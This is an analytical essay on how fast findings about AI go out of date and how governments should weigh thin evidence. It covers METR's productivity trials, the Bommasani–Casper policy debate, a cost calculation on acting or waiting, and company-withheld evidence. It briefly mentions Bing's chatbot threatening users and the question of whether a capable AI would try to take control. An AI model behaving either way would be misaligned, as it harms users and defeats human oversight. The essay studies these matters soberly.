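Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies the internet, argued in *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023) that temporal validity is a kind of external validity in which the new setting is the future. Researchers can check whether a result from Ohio holds in Kenya by repeating the study there, but they can't check whether it holds in 2030 until that year arrives. Since the credibility revolution, political scientists have hoped to build general knowledge by combining many sound but local results. Munger objected that combining results from different years assumes that little else changed in between, which is hard to believe of anything that happens online.

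METR, an AI evaluation group, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if a paper takes two years from first data to publication, the best systems when it is published can handle tasks about eleven times as long as when the data collection began.

Findings about AI go out of date at different rates. A measurement of what AI does for its users can be outdated within months, but a good experiment on how officials react to a warning might hold for years, because their reactions depend mostly on the officials themselves.

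### The trial that developers stopped wanting to join

The best-known example is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

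Asking only the programmers would have given even the direction of the effect wrong, so the trial is a strong argument for causal identification. METR applied this lesson when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because earlier work had shown how badly calibrated such answers are. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative response. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

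METR acknowledged that its result, from sixteen experts using early-2025 tools, could not settle what AI does for programmers in general. It began a larger study of newer tools in August 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *Science and speculation* that participants started dropping out or changing what they worked on because they were so afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

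Suppose that a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and that AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of METR's study so that she can be sure of using AI on them, the study will find no saving. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate for the tasks she submits, but those tasks are no longer typical of her work. If she drops tasks after learning that she can't use AI on them, even that estimate is no longer fair.

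In February 2026, METR published the data it had. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considered the data unreliable. Withholding such tasks would make the time saved look too small, so the figures suggest that the 2025 slowdown had disappeared, and perhaps reversed, within a year.

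Researchers could give everyone in a study AI and randomly choose who receives the next model a few weeks early. Few people would refuse to join, since nobody would have to work without AI. But the study would measure the gain from one model to the next, and wouldn't show how the same people would work without AI.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The *International AI Safety Report* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, AI may advance suddenly and leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk.

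Bommasani and colleagues (2024) were more worried about acting too soon. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, they wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed that researchers first map the risks and measure how much AI adds to existing dangers, and that policymakers then work out which responses suit which conditions. This is close to how a political scientist would want to proceed. There is also a practical argument for it, since a rule based on a mistaken theory can be hard to repeal.

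In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the evidence governments are waiting for may never arrive on its own. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure and what has already happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. By the calculation applied earlier to years without a catastrophe, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

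Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals for producing evidence, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States one.

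Their historical argument is weaker. They set a 1965 statement on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate change beside a 2024 letter about AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart, but people with a good reason to wait would use much the same words as people who were stalling. Tobacco is also a poor match, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence of harm that had happened. Global warming is a better comparison, since scientists predicted it long before they could detect it.

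They also point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, among them a vice president at Meta. Readers should have been told, but the omission doesn't make the argument wrong. The two groups also disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves called for incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about either. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they wrote that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it.

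California has acted on something like this distinction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release models posing an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. A year later, though nobody had observed a mass-casualty AI disaster in the meantime, he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

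### Science and the rules of a court

Cotra, who works at METR, compares science to a court. A judge makes the jury disregard rumours about the defendant, even though rumours are sometimes informative. Scientists similarly exclude many arguments that might persuade a sensible person. This makes both institutions slow. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and Cotra reckons that anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years.

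She is very worried about extinction, but she defends these habits because strict rules let people with different biases and interests agree on some facts. This made her more sympathetic than most of her allies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. She expects that governments that relaxed the link between policy and science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But she also thinks that following these conservative norms for AI has a serious chance of getting people killed, because the technology is changing much faster than researchers can study it.

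She hopes that agreement can speed up too. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and those arguments are over. This is fair, but all three questions were about what people would do with AI. Evidence on whether a much more capable system would try to take control, and succeed, may not appear as gradually.

The comparison with courts is more useful if it includes more than criminal trials. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they imprison someone, but in most civil cases a claim only has to be more likely true than false. They can also order a temporary halt before trial if waiting would cause harm that no later judgment could repair. The amount of proof they require depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

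### One decision, worked through

The same considerations fit into a short calculation. Suppose that a measure costs 1 and would fully prevent a harm of 100, and that the harm has a 5% chance of happening without it. If officials wait, they will learn for certain whether the harm is coming. In a share *w* of the harmful cases, however, they will learn too late to stop it. In the other harmful cases they pay 1 for the measure, and if the danger was never real they pay nothing. The expected cost of waiting is

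0.05 × [100w + 1 × (1 − w)].

If waiting would be too late in 30% of harmful cases, its expected loss is about 1.5, so acting now is better. At 10%, its expected loss is about 0.5, so waiting is better. The two options are equal at about 19%. The probability of harm is 5% throughout, so two officials could agree completely about the evidence and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

The calculation also shows how strong the evidence must be for an official to act now. If waiting is too late 30% of the time, acting now is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 3.3%. If waiting is too late 10% of the time, the probability has to be above about 9.2%.

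Some other options are worth comparing.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 5.00 |
| Wait, if that is too late in 30% of harmful cases | 1.54 |
| Act now | 1.00 |
| Pay 0.1 for reporting rules that cut the 30% to 10%, then wait | 0.65 |
| Wait, if that is too late in 10% of harmful cases | 0.55 |
| Act now, and recover half the cost if the danger proves unreal | 0.53 |

The reporting rules are a simple version of what Casper and colleagues recommend. They don't prevent harm directly, but they make it more likely that a warning comes in time. In this example, they are better than acting at once as long as they cost less than about 0.45. Political scientists could use incidents that are already common to study whether real reporting rules would shorten the delay that much.

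The last row concerns whether the measure itself can be reversed. A pause that governments can lift does less harm than it first appears to, because they can recover part of the loss if they were wrong. The row would not apply if they could not lift the pause in practice, or if a rival used the time to take a permanent lead.

The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that waiting reveals the truth. METR waited for a better answer about programmers and got an unreliable one. If acting after the wait is too late in 10% of harmful cases, and researchers detect the danger in only 80% of the rest, governments fail to stop the harm in 28% of harmful cases. The expected loss from waiting is then about 1.4, even without counting false alarms, and acting now is again the better choice.

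Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the central disagreements about AI will not be resolved until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now. He puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, though he says he doesn't mean the number precisely. At 50%, with the other figures unchanged, waiting would be the better choice only if waiting meant acting too late in about 1% of harmful cases or fewer. Someone who shares his probability therefore hardly needs his claim about timing to reject waiting. That claim matters far more to people who think the risk is a few per cent, and the evidence on it is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels moved closer together on the pace of AI as they watched it advance, but nothing comparable has happened on extinction.

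### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The companies that build AI hold some of the best evidence about it. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. METR looked at computing power, staffing, employee surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. The study's estimates led the *AI 2027* team to bring its forecasts forward in November.

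METR's main estimate is that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the rest of research. METR also tentatively credits AI with a share of the acceleration at Anthropic, but this causal claim has no comparison group, because no otherwise identical company has researchers working without AI.

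A political scientist would next ask for the data. In 2015 the *American Journal of Political Science* began having an outside archive rerun the analysis in each quantitative article before publication. Nobody can do this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the withheld material had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most useful for that material.

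If Anthropic mainly removed what would help its competitors, the hidden evidence may well point to faster progress than the published evidence does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He also notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once without lastingly accelerating. An outsider who doubted METR's conclusion in early November could therefore have been reasoning well from all the evidence available to them.

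Outsiders without internal data have to rely on assumptions. After Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there could produce. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. If AI systems write twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Kwa works at METR but was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling and his conclusion.

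Access to private information can change reviewers' conclusions as well as their confidence in them. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not easily judge that disagreement.

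Companies may also let reviewers publish less when they give them more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the same report, relied only on the company's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. In the November assessment, METR saw far more but could publish much less of what mattered. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, though such a pattern would not be surprising.

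Six weeks before that assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should aim to let outside scientists read the evidence and form their own view of the difficult judgements, though the scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. Without that access, she argued, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepted that companies' secrets would prevent full openness, and they were the main reason the November assessment fell well short of her aim.

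Social scientists have a partial solution for data they can't publish. Government statistical agencies let approved researchers analyse confidential tax or census records in secure facilities, and a sceptic can apply for the same access. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on similar infrastructure for AI, so that third parties can examine systems thoroughly without exposing companies' intellectual property. A second team could then repeat METR's analysis on the unredacted data. If that team also took eleven weeks, it would report in early 2027 on the pace of research in October 2026.
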